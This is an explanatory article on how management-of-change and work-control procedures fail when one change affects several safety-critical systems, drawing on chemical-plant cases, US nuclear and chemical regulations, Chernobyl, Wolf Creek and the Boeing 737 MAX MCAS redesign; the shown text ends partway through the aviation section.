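# How Procedures and Management Fail When One Change Affects Several Safety-Critical Systems

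## Changes, tests and the procedures that control them

People who run power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and telephone networks constantly test, repair, replace and reset equipment. Before most of these jobs, somebody considers the hazards and signs a form, which normally treats the job as belonging to one system. This causes trouble when the job also affects another system, whose engineers never saw the form. At Chernobyl in 1986, the planners of a turbine test regarded it as electrical work, and the test destroyed the reactor.

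A *change* here is any test, repair, modification, software update or altered setting that puts a system in a state it was not in before. Tests count, even though they may leave nothing altered, because the plant runs in an unfamiliar state during them. Systems *interact* when they share a power supply, pipe, network, signal, crew or protective device, so that altering one alters another. A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people, or remove a protection against that.

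*Work control* means the procedures that decide which jobs may go ahead, when, by whom and alongside which other jobs. Its basic document is the *permit to work*, a signed paper that authorises one job under stated conditions and shows operators what is out of service. *Management of change* is a formal review of a change's hazards before anyone makes the change, with named approvers and a record. It starts with *screening*, which identifies the changes that need full assessment. An *independent review* is a check by someone who did not plan the change and does not rely on the planner's assumptions. *Rollback* means returning a system to its state before the change. This is often easy for a software setting but may be impossible once a pipe has burst. An *AI agent*, which can also make changes, is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing settings,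 without a human choosing each step.

### How one job reaches several systems

One change most commonly affects several systems through a shared support, such as a power supply or a common pipe. *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* (Kletz, 1976), a newsletter Kletz wrote as safety adviser to the petrochemicals division of the British company ICI, describes a works that fed its breathing masks from a branch off the top of the compressed-air main. This worked for thirty years. By then everybody had forgotten why the branch came off the top, and when a crew renewed the main, they moved it to the bottom. A slug of water later entered the main and all of it ran into the small vessel meant to catch moisture, which filled faster than it could drain. A man working inside a tank got a faceful of water through his mask, but he signalled for help and was unharmed.

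A job can also affect other systems when someone switches off a protection to do the work. *The Management of Organisational Change* (Kletz, 2003) describes an ethylene plant that was starting up after a long maintenance shutdown. The wires from one column's level indicator were still loose, and the valves between a downstream drum and its level instruments were still shut. This was sensible during maintenance but dangerous during start-up. Cold liquid began flowing at 2 a.m., and nobody checked the column thoroughly until noon. By then the liquid had overflowed through both vessels into the flare stack, which cracked from the cold and caught fire.

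A change can defeat a protective device without anyone touching the device itself. In another case from the 1976 newsletter, a start-up team put a temporary filter in a compressor's suction line, between the compressor and the trip meant to stop it if the suction pressure fell. When the filter choked, the trip was upstream of it and did not detect the low pressure at the compressor. The compressor kept running, pulled a vacuum and drew in air, which set off a reaction further down the process. The resulting fire did more than £100,000 of damage.

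The remaining route is *incompatible concurrent work*, in which two jobs are each safe alone but hazardous when done at the same time. For example, welding on a platform becomes hazardous if another crew opens a petrol line underneath it that afternoon. Both permits can be correct, so only someone who looks at the two jobs together can find the hazard.

### Permits and physical isolation

Before a crew opens a pump or a pipe, operators isolate it. They close the valves, cut the power, and attach locks and tags so that nobody reopens the valves or restores the power by mistake. A supervisor then issues the permit. The crew does the job and hands the equipment back, and someone from operations accepts it, removes the locks and returns it to service.

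The main US rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, 29 CFR 1910.119. It requires safe work practices for lockout and tagout and for opening equipment, and a permit for welding or other spark-producing work "on or near" a covered process. The permit must record the dates, the object the crew will work on, and that the fire precautions are in place. The permit paragraph does not require the issuer to compare the permit with others open that day, and the employer has to keep it only until the job is finished. A plant can therefore comply with the paragraph and still have no list of jobs that clash. Good plants keep such a list as part of their own work control.

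A permit is also a poor way to judge whether a job alters the plant. Kletz complained that a permit or workshop chit had often been the only paperwork for cheap modifications. He suggested printing two questions on it: "Is this a modification?" and "If so, has it been authorised?"

### Management of change under the US chemical rule

The authorisation that Kletz wanted became a federal requirement with OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the final rule of 24 February that year. Paragraph (l) applies when an employer alters the chemicals in a process, its technology, its equipment or the way people run it, or alters a facility in a way that bears on the process. Before any such change the employer's written procedures must deal with:

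- its technical basis
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- the authorisation it requires

Before start-up, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose tasks the change will affect. The employer also updates the plant's safety information and operating procedures to match. If the change is big enough to alter the safety information, a separate pre-startup review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and the management-of-change requirements have been met.

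On paper, the rule handles interactions rather well. It treats any group of interconnected vessels as a single process, however the organisation divides responsibility for them, and includes separate vessels if their location means they could be involved in the same release. But paragraph (l) lets the employer choose who approves a change, and does not require the approver to be independent of whoever proposed it. No regulator approves changes in advance.

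Paragraph (l) does not require review of a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without some such exemption, even replacing a gasket would require a review. But the exemption can let through a change that affects another system if the specification omits a feature that system depends on. In the compressed-air case discussed earlier, a crew replaced old pipe with new pipe. If the main's specification did not state where the breathing-air branch joined it, the job would arguably have passed as a replacement in kind, even though that location mattered to the breathing-air system.

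### The US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59

Reactor operators in the United States must leave some decisions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, as of July 2026, defines changes and tests by reference to the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it is safe. A change is a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. A test falls under the rule if it uses equipment outside the design limits in the report, or in a way that is inconsistent with the report's analyses.

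Screening decides whether a proposal is any of these things. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a part of its inspection manual, separates that question from whether the NRC must approve the proposal first. The plant's engineers answer the second question using eight criteria. Four ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the plant's safety analysis report, in the likelihood of a malfunction of important equipment, or in the consequences of either. Two ask whether the change could produce an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any that the report evaluates. The last two ask whether the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or depart from the report's methods of evaluation.

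If the change meets any criterion or requires amending the plant's technical specifications, which form part of the licence, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead. Otherwise, the operator may proceed, but must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC brief descriptions of such changes at least every 24 months. The regulator may therefore learn of a wrongly screened change long after it was made.

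All eight criteria measure the change against the safety analysis report. This makes the rule far more exact than the chemical one, but an interaction missing from the report is hard to catch, except through the two novelty criteria, which depend on somebody imagining it. The rule also treats the report as including the results of earlier evaluations. The baseline therefore shifts over time, and a series of small increases could in principle add up without any single one being more than minimal.

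Sorting changes by label is another weakness. Where another regulation sets more specific criteria for a kind of change, 50.59 does not apply. This caused long confusion over fire protection. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, wrote to the NRC that fire-protection changes should go through a separate licence condition, and through 50.59 as well only if they affected other design functions (NEI, 1999). That division is reasonable, but it requires the engineer responsible for a fire-protection change to know already that it affects something else.

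The NRC adopted the rule's present wording in 1999, after concerns about changes at some plants and after finding that its own staff and the industry read the old text differently. Another revision is under way. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the proposal would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal, and would let those with an acceptable validation programme change some methods without the NRC review they now need. These amendments are a small part of NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, for which Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists a final publication date of 29 December 2026. Risk models could help with interactions, since a good one traces shared power and cooling in more detail than prose does, but their results will not include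 the risk from any dependency the modellers left out.

### Flixborough and the control of modifications

The chemical industry adopted these procedures in response to a disaster at the Nypro works at Flixborough, England. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, Mundy (2024) draws on the official Court of Inquiry's report and starts the story earlier than most summaries do. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of a reactor to deal with a small leak. The water contained nitrates from a treatment additive, which cracked the steel. Mundy, a process safety engineer at bp, doubts that even a formal review would necessarily have caught this, because it would have needed someone who knew the water chemistry and someone who knew how steel corrodes.

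The day after finding the crack, managers met and decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a pipe. The works engineer had left, his successor had not yet arrived, and the managers treated the job as routine plumbing. The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the openings were at different heights, the bypass needed a dog-leg. Nobody calculated whether the pipe, or the flexible bellows connected to it, would withstand the strain. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody pressure-tested the assembly before fitting it, and a support that one man had sketched was never installed.

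The bypass held for two months. On 1 June 1974, during a start-up, it ruptured at a higher pressure and temperature than it had previously withstood, and the explosion killed 28 people. It is not certain why conditions were harsher that day, because the blast destroyed the control-room records and killed the best witnesses. However, a shortage of nitrogen had already forced the crew to depart from the written start-up procedure.

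From February 1975, managers and engineers in Kletz's division met nearly every week to discuss this and similar accidents. They agreed that a competent manager and an engineer must authorise every modification in writing, however cheap or temporary. They defined a modification by its possible effects on flow, temperature, pressure, composition or corrosivity, and their checklist included effects upstream and downstream. Kletz also advised people to assume that every new valve cuts some equipment off from its protective device until someone proves that it doesn't. This still seems the best short advice on the subject. For start-ups, when the pressure to skip checks is greatest, he wanted a "modifications man" who was separate from the commissioning team.

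Staffing changes came under the same discipline much later. Kletz argued in 2003 that a reorganisation, like any other change, needs competent approval, a guide sheet and a follow-up. His main example was Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, where the company had moved the engineers to Melbourne in the early 1990s. Operators could still telephone them, but lost the informal control-room conversations in which people can admit that they don't understand something. In 1998 a heat exchanger became extremely cold, nobody on duty knew that warming it suddenly could shatter it, and two people died. Kletz chose the cases he used as evidence, and Longford also had design faults, but it is plausible that the reorganisation removed the people who would have recognised a dangerous change. Regulators have adopted the idea unevenly. The US offshore rule, in eCFR's *What criteria for management of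 change must my SEMS program meet?*, requires review of personnel changes, including those involving contractors, but paragraph (l) of the chemical rule does not mention personnel changes.

### Four points of failure

In any industry, control of a change can fail at four points: classifying it, authorising it, telling the groups it affects, and reassessing it when conditions alter. The 1976 newsletter includes an example of each failure.

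Someone blanked off the 6-inch vent on a heated storage tank, leaving a 3-inch branch as the vent. Because the job was so simple, it was wrongly classified as needing only a permit. The smaller vent later choked, and compressed air at 75 psig burst the tank, which had a design pressure of 5 psig, killing two men.

Authorisation fails when the approver doesn't recognise the gaps in his own knowledge. A plant engineer replaced a heat exchanger with a length of pipe and did not consult the piping specialists, because his pipe was straight and the one at Flixborough had been bent. The straight pipe had no support and would have pushed the neighbouring bellows sideways. A senior engineer happened to walk round the plant a few days before start-up and asked about it.

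Kletz found that nobody could discover who had made several minor modifications or when. The plants ran four shifts, and all of them denied making the changes. Without this information, nobody can warn the operators next door about such changes.

Even careful people miss the need for reassessment. On one plant, the start-up team knew that modifications have consequences and had looked for them each time. A year later they repeated the relief valve review anyway and found twelve places where its original assumptions no longer held. In one, a valve sized for a single inlet now had two, and was too small if both were in use at once. The staff decided to repeat the review after another year.

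## Nuclear investigations: the Chernobyl turbine test and the Wolf Creek drain-down

Instruments and logs recorded two nuclear events almost minute by minute, so investigators could see when each group acted and what it knew. At Chernobyl in 1986, a turbine test also changed conditions in the reactor that supplied the turbine's steam. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in 1994, two valve jobs together opened a path for water to drain from the reactor.

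*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, contains more than one account of the accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote it to correct its own 1986 report, INSAG-1. Annex I is the report of a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg, which was less critical of the operators than INSAG was.

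### What the turbine test was for

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even if the station loses its outside supply. Diesel generators take time to start, and the chief designer of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, proposed using the turbine to supply power until they did. A turbine that has lost its steam keeps spinning for a while, and its generator can power some pumps as it slows, a process engineers call the rundown. The design relied on the rundown for the worst accident the designers considered, in which a large coolant pipe breaks and the plant also loses power.

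The test was an overdue safety test. The commission thought it should have been part of the trials before commercial operation, but Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without it. A 1982 trial on Unit 3 had shown that the generator could not supply adequate current for long enough as it slowed. Engineers improved the system that regulates the generator and ran further tests in 1984 and 1985.

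Between 1982 and 1986, the generator test grew to involve more of the reactor's cooling equipment. In 1982 and 1984, the plan was to connect the slowing generator to one main circulating pump on each side of the reactor. In 1985 and 1986, it was two on each side, or four of the reactor's eight. From 1984, the plan also included disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, which injects water if a pipe breaks.

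The test's planners nevertheless saw it as essentially a matter for the non-nuclear side of the plant. *Chernobyl*, an account by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, blames poor exchange of information between the test team and the people running the reactor. As a result, it says, the test programme lacked adequate precautions and the operators did not know that an electrical test could endanger the reactor.

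The commission traced the mistake to classification, the first of the four points at which control of a change can fail. It concluded in section I-4.1 of its report that the programme should not have been regarded as purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the protection system. Such a test should have needed approval from the general designer, the chief design engineer, the institute responsible for the reactor's physics, and the regulator, but the rules in force did not require the plant's managers to ask any of them.

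Anatoly Dyatlov, who drew up the programme, came from the reactor side, so poor communication between two teams can't be the whole explanation. He was the deputy chief engineer for operations and was in the control room that night. The commission found nothing wrong with the idea of the test and thought the programme and the operating rules together were enough to do it safely under the planned conditions. But it criticised the planners for not knowing how an RBMK would behave. Another engineer at the same plant would probably not have known either, which is why the commission's list of approvers consists of outsiders.

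### The physics behind the test conditions

*Reactivity* measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

In an RBMK, the cooling water also absorbs neutrons. When some of it boils, the less dense steam absorbs fewer, so more neutrons survive and reactivity increases. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that such a reactor has a *positive void coefficient*. More power made more steam, which raised power further. Hotter fuel reduces reactivity, and at normal output this effect was stronger than that of the steam. According to OECD NEA, the steam effect dominated below about 20% of maximum power, and the reactor became prone to sudden surges. Maximum power was 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat.

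The chain reaction also produces xenon-135, which strongly absorbs neutrons. At steady high power, the reactor destroys xenon about as fast as it forms, but after operators reduce power, xenon builds up for some hours. They then have to withdraw control rods to keep the reaction going.

The *operating reactivity margin* is the reactivity that operators would add by withdrawing all the rods, expressed as a number of standard rods. A margin of 8 means the rods still in the core are absorbing as many neutrons as 8 standard rods. The plant's rules required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26, and an immediate shutdown if it fell to 15.

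### From the first power reduction to the explosion

The commission's chronology gives these conditions (power is heat output):

| Time | Power (MW) | Margin (rods) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | | 31 | Staff begin reducing power |
| 03:47 | 1,600 | | Reactor reaches half power |
| 07:10 | 1,500 | 13.2 | Margin is below the shutdown limit |
| 14:00 | about half power | | Staff isolate emergency cooling; the grid controller in Kiev asks for a postponement |
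| 23:10 | about half power | 26 | Power reduction resumes |
| 26 April, 00:28 | about 500, then 30 | | Power collapses during a switch between automatic controls |
| 01:03 | 200 | | Power is stable; the seventh main pump starts, and the eighth four minutes later |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | 8 | Last recorded state before the test |
| 01:23:04 | 200 | | Turbine valves close and the rundown begins |
| 01:23:40 | | | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
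| 01:23:43 | over 530 | | Alarms signal a runaway |

On the first morning the margin stayed below the shutdown limit for about six hours, and the staff kept the reactor running. They had some excuse, because the computer program that calculated the margin was leaving out 12 rods and no instruction covered an unreliable reading. The commission still counted the continued operation as a violation, though not one that contributed to the accident.

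The reactivity margin recovered during the grid controller's postponement of the test, reaching 26 rods by 23:10. The postponement did harm by prolonging the isolation of emergency cooling, which the chief engineer had authorised for the test. The system stayed out of service for more than eleven hours. IAEA describes all eleven as half-power operation, but by the commission's chronology the power reduction resumed after about nine. Emergency cooling would not have prevented the accident, but somebody should have asked at 14:00 whether approval to isolate it for the test also covered a long delay.

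The power collapse at 00:28 mattered far more. INSAG-1 had called it an operator error, but the commission could not establish the cause, and Dyatlov said that the control system was not working properly. Xenon was now accumulating at very low power, so operators withdrew more control rods to raise the power again. They stabilised the reactor at 200 MW, although the test programme specified 700 MW. INSAG criticised them for altering the test on the spot to suit the conditions instead of stopping to think. It argued that when a procedure will not work as planned, the test should stop while people evaluate the proposed changes through a process planned in advance.

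In a September 1995 article in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI), Dyatlov explained why he had chosen 700 MW for the test programme. He had expected to check the main safety valves before the rundown, which takes considerable power because one valve passes 725 tonnes of steam an hour. The rundown needed much less. After the power collapsed, he decided that 200 MW was adequate, and he denied INSAG's claim that the crew had been unable to reach 700 MW. If he is right, he had set the programme's power level for the valve check and saw no reason to keep to it for the rundown. Yet the commission thought that the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, so the figure may have been a safety limit without anyone knowing it, though nobody had done the calculations to confirm this.

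Staff were also using the turbine for a test outside the rundown programme. Between 00:41 and 01:16, they disconnected it from the grid to measure its vibration as it slowed. The unit's other turbine had been off since 13:05 the previous day. With both disconnected, the reactor would normally have shut down automatically, so the staff blocked the shutdown signal. The rules allowed this at low load, and the commission did not blame them for it.

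The extra pumps, by contrast, were in the programme. Four pumps would slow down with the turbine while the other four, on the outside supply, continued to cool the reactor. An RBMK normally ran on six. With eight pumps running and the core producing little heat, water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point. This gap, called *subcooling*, was so small that a slight rise in power could turn a lot of water into steam. INSAG thought that running the reactor this way could have destroyed it without any other cause. The commission attributed the small subcooling mainly to the low power, and suspected that the extra flow, if anything, hindered the runaway.

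The crew could see little of this. Below 10% power, the automatic controls lost the signals from detectors inside the core, and operators relied on detectors outside it, all at mid-height. The equipment that calculated the reactivity margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each reading. Specialists at another plant worked out the figure of 8 rods after the accident.

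The rundown went smoothly. Coolant flow fell by 10–15% over about 35 seconds, and power did not rise before an operator pressed the shutdown button.

In an RBMK, each main control rod had a length of graphite hanging below it. When the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel beneath the graphite, and the graphite pushed this water out as the rod came down. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the bottom of the core increased before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. Engineers call this a *positive scram* (a scram is an emergency shutdown). Full insertion took 18 seconds. Calculations cited by the commission indicate that a shutdown would have reduced reactivity strongly with a margin of 30 rods, but with 7 it would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

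This complicates the advice to stop and think. The commission suspected that using the emergency shutdown at any time after about 00:30 would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. Dyatlov likewise argued that cancelling the rundown at the last moment would have changed nothing, because the crew would still have pressed the shutdown button. If so, reassessment had to come earlier. The rules already required a shutdown on the morning of the 25th. The postponement and 23:10, before the crew left half power, were also natural times to reconsider. Even at 00:28, when the reactor had almost shut itself down, they could perhaps have left it there, but half an hour later the ordinary way of making the reactor safe was probably the most dangerous thing they could do.

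### The dispute over blame

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff. INSAG found this plausible and based INSAG-1 on it, although it had no means of checking whether the rules in question were appropriate. In INSAG-7 it withdrew or weakened most of the specific charges:

- No rule had banned sustained operation below 700 MW, though INSAG thought there should have been one.
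- Isolating emergency cooling was permissible with the chief engineer's approval, which the staff had. The commission nevertheless found a breach of another operating rule, so the plant's own documents conflicted.
- No document prohibited running all eight pumps, although the flow through some of them exceeded the limit.
- The rules required staff to block the two-turbine shutdown signal at such low power. Had it operated, it might simply have destroyed the reactor sooner.

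The charge of running with too small a margin still stood, but its meaning changed. Operators understood the margin as a reserve for keeping power evenly distributed through a very large core, and nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

People outside the plant did know about the rods. Physicists had discovered the positive scram in late 1983, during the start-up of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The commission says it also appeared in the start-up tests of Chernobyl's Unit 4. That December, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, warned that triggering the emergency protection after a power reduction might increase reactivity. In February 1984 the chief designer's organisation told the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit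 or corrected the rods. According to INSAG, many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was a poor remedy anyway, since by the commission's reckoning it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and it criticized the unapproved changes to the test most strongly. The commission placed more weight on the design. It also observed that the Chernobyl staff were no better and no worse than those at other Soviet plants, which makes it hard to explain the accident by extraordinary misconduct.

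Dyatlov thought even the revised report was a prosecution. He had a personal stake, having spent nearly four years in prison over the accident, but several of his points agree with the commission's findings. He wrote in NEI that the crew calmly pressed the button to shut the reactor down when the work was finished, and that the shutdown system then blew it up. The commission could not establish why they pressed it, but it found no earlier runaway that would have forced them to. Dyatlov also asked how operators could have compensated for design errors they did not know about.

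Dyatlov's defence is weaker on the reactivity margin. He accepted that the crew had overlooked a fall from the permitted 15 rods to 8, and calculated that the missing seven had added only 0.14% to a void effect that was already 2.5–3%. His calculation omits the low margin's effect on the shutdown system. On the commission's figures, the emergency rods would have slightly reduced reactivity in the first six seconds with a margin of 15, but with 7 they increased it. Dyatlov answered that a properly designed reactor's shutdown system does not depend on such a margin. He was right, and this shifts most of the blame to the designers.

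The crew did not know about the rods, but that does not excuse the way the test continued. They could still see that the power was well below the level specified in the programme and that a second test had intervened. They could have taken the changed plan back for review on those grounds alone.

### Two valve jobs at Wolf Creek

The Wolf Creek event lasted about a minute and injured nobody. On 17 September 1994, operators were cooling the reactor after shutting it down. Its water was still at about 300°F and 340 psi, and would have boiled violently if it lost pressure. The *residual heat removal system*, which removes the heat a reactor produces after shutdown, has two parallel sets of pumps and pipes called trains. Train A was in use, and the operators were preparing to start train B.

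NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-03* (1995) describes the two jobs that conflicted. Leaking valves had diluted the boron in train B's pipes. Boron absorbs neutrons, so pumping the diluted water into the reactor would have reduced the margin against restarting the chain reaction. To restore the boron, operators had to circulate the water in those pipes through the refuelling water storage tank, a large reserve of borated water. This meant opening a manual valve on the line back to the tank.

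Meanwhile, a maintenance crew was repairing a leak on a valve in train A and testing the valve's motor. The valve separated train A from a crossover pipe connecting the two trains, and the test required the crew to open and close it.

An operator had already opened the manual valve when the train A valve opened for its test. With both valves open, about 9,200 gallons of water flowed from the reactor system through train A and the crossover pipe into the tank in roughly a minute, and the pressure fell to about 225 psi. The operators then recognised the unintended path and closed the train A valve.

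The NRC worried most about the pipe at the other end, a single 24-inch header that carried water from the tank to the residual heat removal pumps, the charging pumps, the high-head injection pumps and the containment spray pumps. These include the pumps that would replace lost water and cool the core in an emergency. The escaping reactor water was flowing into this header, where it could have turned to steam. Starting a pump that draws steam instead of water can wreck it. The same mistake could thus have caused a loss of coolant and, because all these pumps shared one header, disabled the equipment for dealing with it.

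NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-03, Supplement 1* (1996) reports that, if nobody had closed the path, analysts expected the water level could have fallen far enough within five minutes for the working heat removal pump to lose its supply and fail. They expected the core to be uncovered in less than an hour. Even after operators closed the path, steam or air trapped at the pump inlets could still have threatened the emergency pumps. The supplement also cites an NRC study that found 19 losses of coolant at shut-down reactors, only two of them at temperatures and pressures high enough to fill the tank's piping with steam. NRC staff estimated the frequency of such an event at once in a thousand reactor-years or more.

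### The missing lock and the unused review

The shift supervisor had recognised the danger. He allowed the train A valve test on condition that the manual valve to the tank and train B's crossover valve stayed shut. But he put no tag or padlock on the manual valve, so the condition depended on everyone remembering it. The boron job broke that condition, and the shift supervisor, supervising operator and reactor operator all failed to recognise that the job was incompatible with the valve test.

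Wolf Creek also had an *emergent-work process* for assessing unscheduled jobs, which accumulate during a shutdown while the control room is busy. The process was meant to take some of that burden off the operators. According to the NRC, nobody used it for the train A valve. This was a serious omission because train A was then the only available train of a safety system.

The written procedure for starting train B provided the necessary protection by requiring operators to close the train A valve before the section that opened the line to the tank. But the valve was opened under a separate work request, which the maintenance crew was working under. In *Reply to Notice of Violations*, Carns (1995), chief executive of the company that ran the plant, accepted that licensed operators had allowed two incompatible activities at the same time, and enclosed a cheque for the $25,000 penalty.

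The reply also describes a smaller lapse on the previous day. A test procedure for valves in the same heat removal system required the reactor to be in a colder state than it was. The supervising operator marked that step "not applicable" and the test went ahead, contrary to a precaution in the procedure.

The company's weaker remedies relied on memory. It held briefings, sent an electronic message to all operations staff and stopped normal work for a day to stress the importance of following procedures. It also added a placard to the manual valve with an instruction to check the position of both crossover valves with the control room. More usefully, it fitted a lock with its own key and required approval from the operations manager or vice-president before anyone opened the valve. Its engineers also worked out when the boron treatment was unnecessary and identified another route for it that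 avoided the valve. This last change was the best because it removed the need to open the valve, which could conflict with other work.

Wolf Creek had also received warnings from elsewhere. In 1990, operators at the Braidwood plant in Illinois accidentally sent more than 9,000 gallons of reactor water to the storage tank, also while preparing to change heat removal trains. The following year the NRC issued Information Notice 91-42, whose title includes the phrase "Poor Coordination Between Operations and Maintenance Personnel During Valve Testing and Manipulations". That phrase also describes what happened at Wolf Creek three years later. But in an information notice the NRC only asks plants to consider whether a problem applies to them, and this one, like the message about the RBMK's rods, circulated without creating a barrier to the error.

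### Wrong classification and uncompared jobs

The two events call for different controls. Chernobyl's planners put one test in the wrong category, so the people who best understood the reactor did not have to approve it. Wider approval would have been worthwhile, but it might not have prevented the accident. Designers' representatives had taken part in the 1982 trial, and when the design organisation later learned of the rod defect, it did not change the operating rules. Screening in the style of 10 CFR 50.59 would also have had little basis for judging the test, because the design documents contained no safety analysis for low power.

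At Wolf Creek, the necessary experts were present. Both valve jobs had approval, and the supervisor knew the condition that made the first one safe, but nobody checked the second job against that condition before opening the manual valve. Someone reviewing a list of open jobs could have caught the conflict, and a padlock would have kept the valve closed even if everyone had forgotten the condition.

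## Aviation investigations: Boeing 737 MAX, Überlingen and Swissair 111

Before an airline can carry passengers in a modified aircraft, someone has to show that the modification meets the safety rules. The evidence is divided by system, and different specialists approve each part. On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers expanded one software function late in the project, and some of the people whose work depended on its original scope did not find out. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people. The 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen involved a night of maintenance, and the 1998 crash of Swissair 111 involved a new entertainment system. These were more ordinary jobs, but they also affected protections that other people relied on.

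### What MCAS was for

The *stabiliser* is the small horizontal wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots or computers adjust its angle to keep the aircraft balanced, which pilots call trimming. The *elevator* is hinged to the stabiliser's back edge and moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, it overpowers the elevator, and a pilot pulling back on the column can no longer raise the nose.

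The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the new aircraft would handle like the old ones. When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, without a command from the pilot.

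Boeing originally intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make. It activated only when both g-force and angle of attack were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is accusatory, but it draws on internal emails and interviews that other investigations lacked.

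The larger movement was reasonable in itself, because a control surface has less effect at lower airspeeds. But several other decisions depended on MCAS being weak.

### What depended on the old limit

MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. These sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment sometimes hit them. Under the original limit, a false reading could make MCAS move the stabiliser only slightly before it stopped, but the new limit allowed four times as much movement. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had not rated an unwanted activation as serious enough to require a second sensor.

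The MCAS on the 737 MAX lacked three protections that Boeing had already built into the version on the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's MCAS took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot stop it by pulling back on the column.

The next assumption was that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes Boeing's reasoning. FAA guidance for test flights allowed a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

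At that speed, MCAS would have reached the old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stopped, however slowly the pilot reacted. Reaching the new limit of 2.5 degrees took more than nine seconds, so the size of the upset now depended on the pilot's reaction time. Keeping it small relied on the assumption that the pilot would react within four seconds, rather than on the limit.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the assumption about pilot response times, and cited NASA research in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even with malfunctions they expected. Boeing had its own contrary evidence from November 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabiliser and judged the result "catastrophic", the FAA's category for a failure expected to kill people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.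 Boeing repeated the finding in six revisions of an internal engineering document, including one dated 30 March 2016, the day managers approved the larger MCAS. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of giving the document to the FAA.

MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had trimmed against it. In June 2016, a test pilot reported that it was countering his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. One engineer wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not regard this as a safety problem. A review meeting on 22 June also discussed a sensor that wrongly read high. According to the minutes, the group saw no need for a redesign because other systems would react too and "MCAS is small in comparison". That description fit the version Boeing had replaced in March better than the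 new one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did not respond.

Boeing expected crews to treat an unwanted activation as an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which had a checklist. But unlike an ordinary runaway, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also produces wrong airspeed and altitude readings and sets off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined these warnings together. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators linked this to Boeing's classification of the hazard. Boeing had rated it "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations in the simulator.

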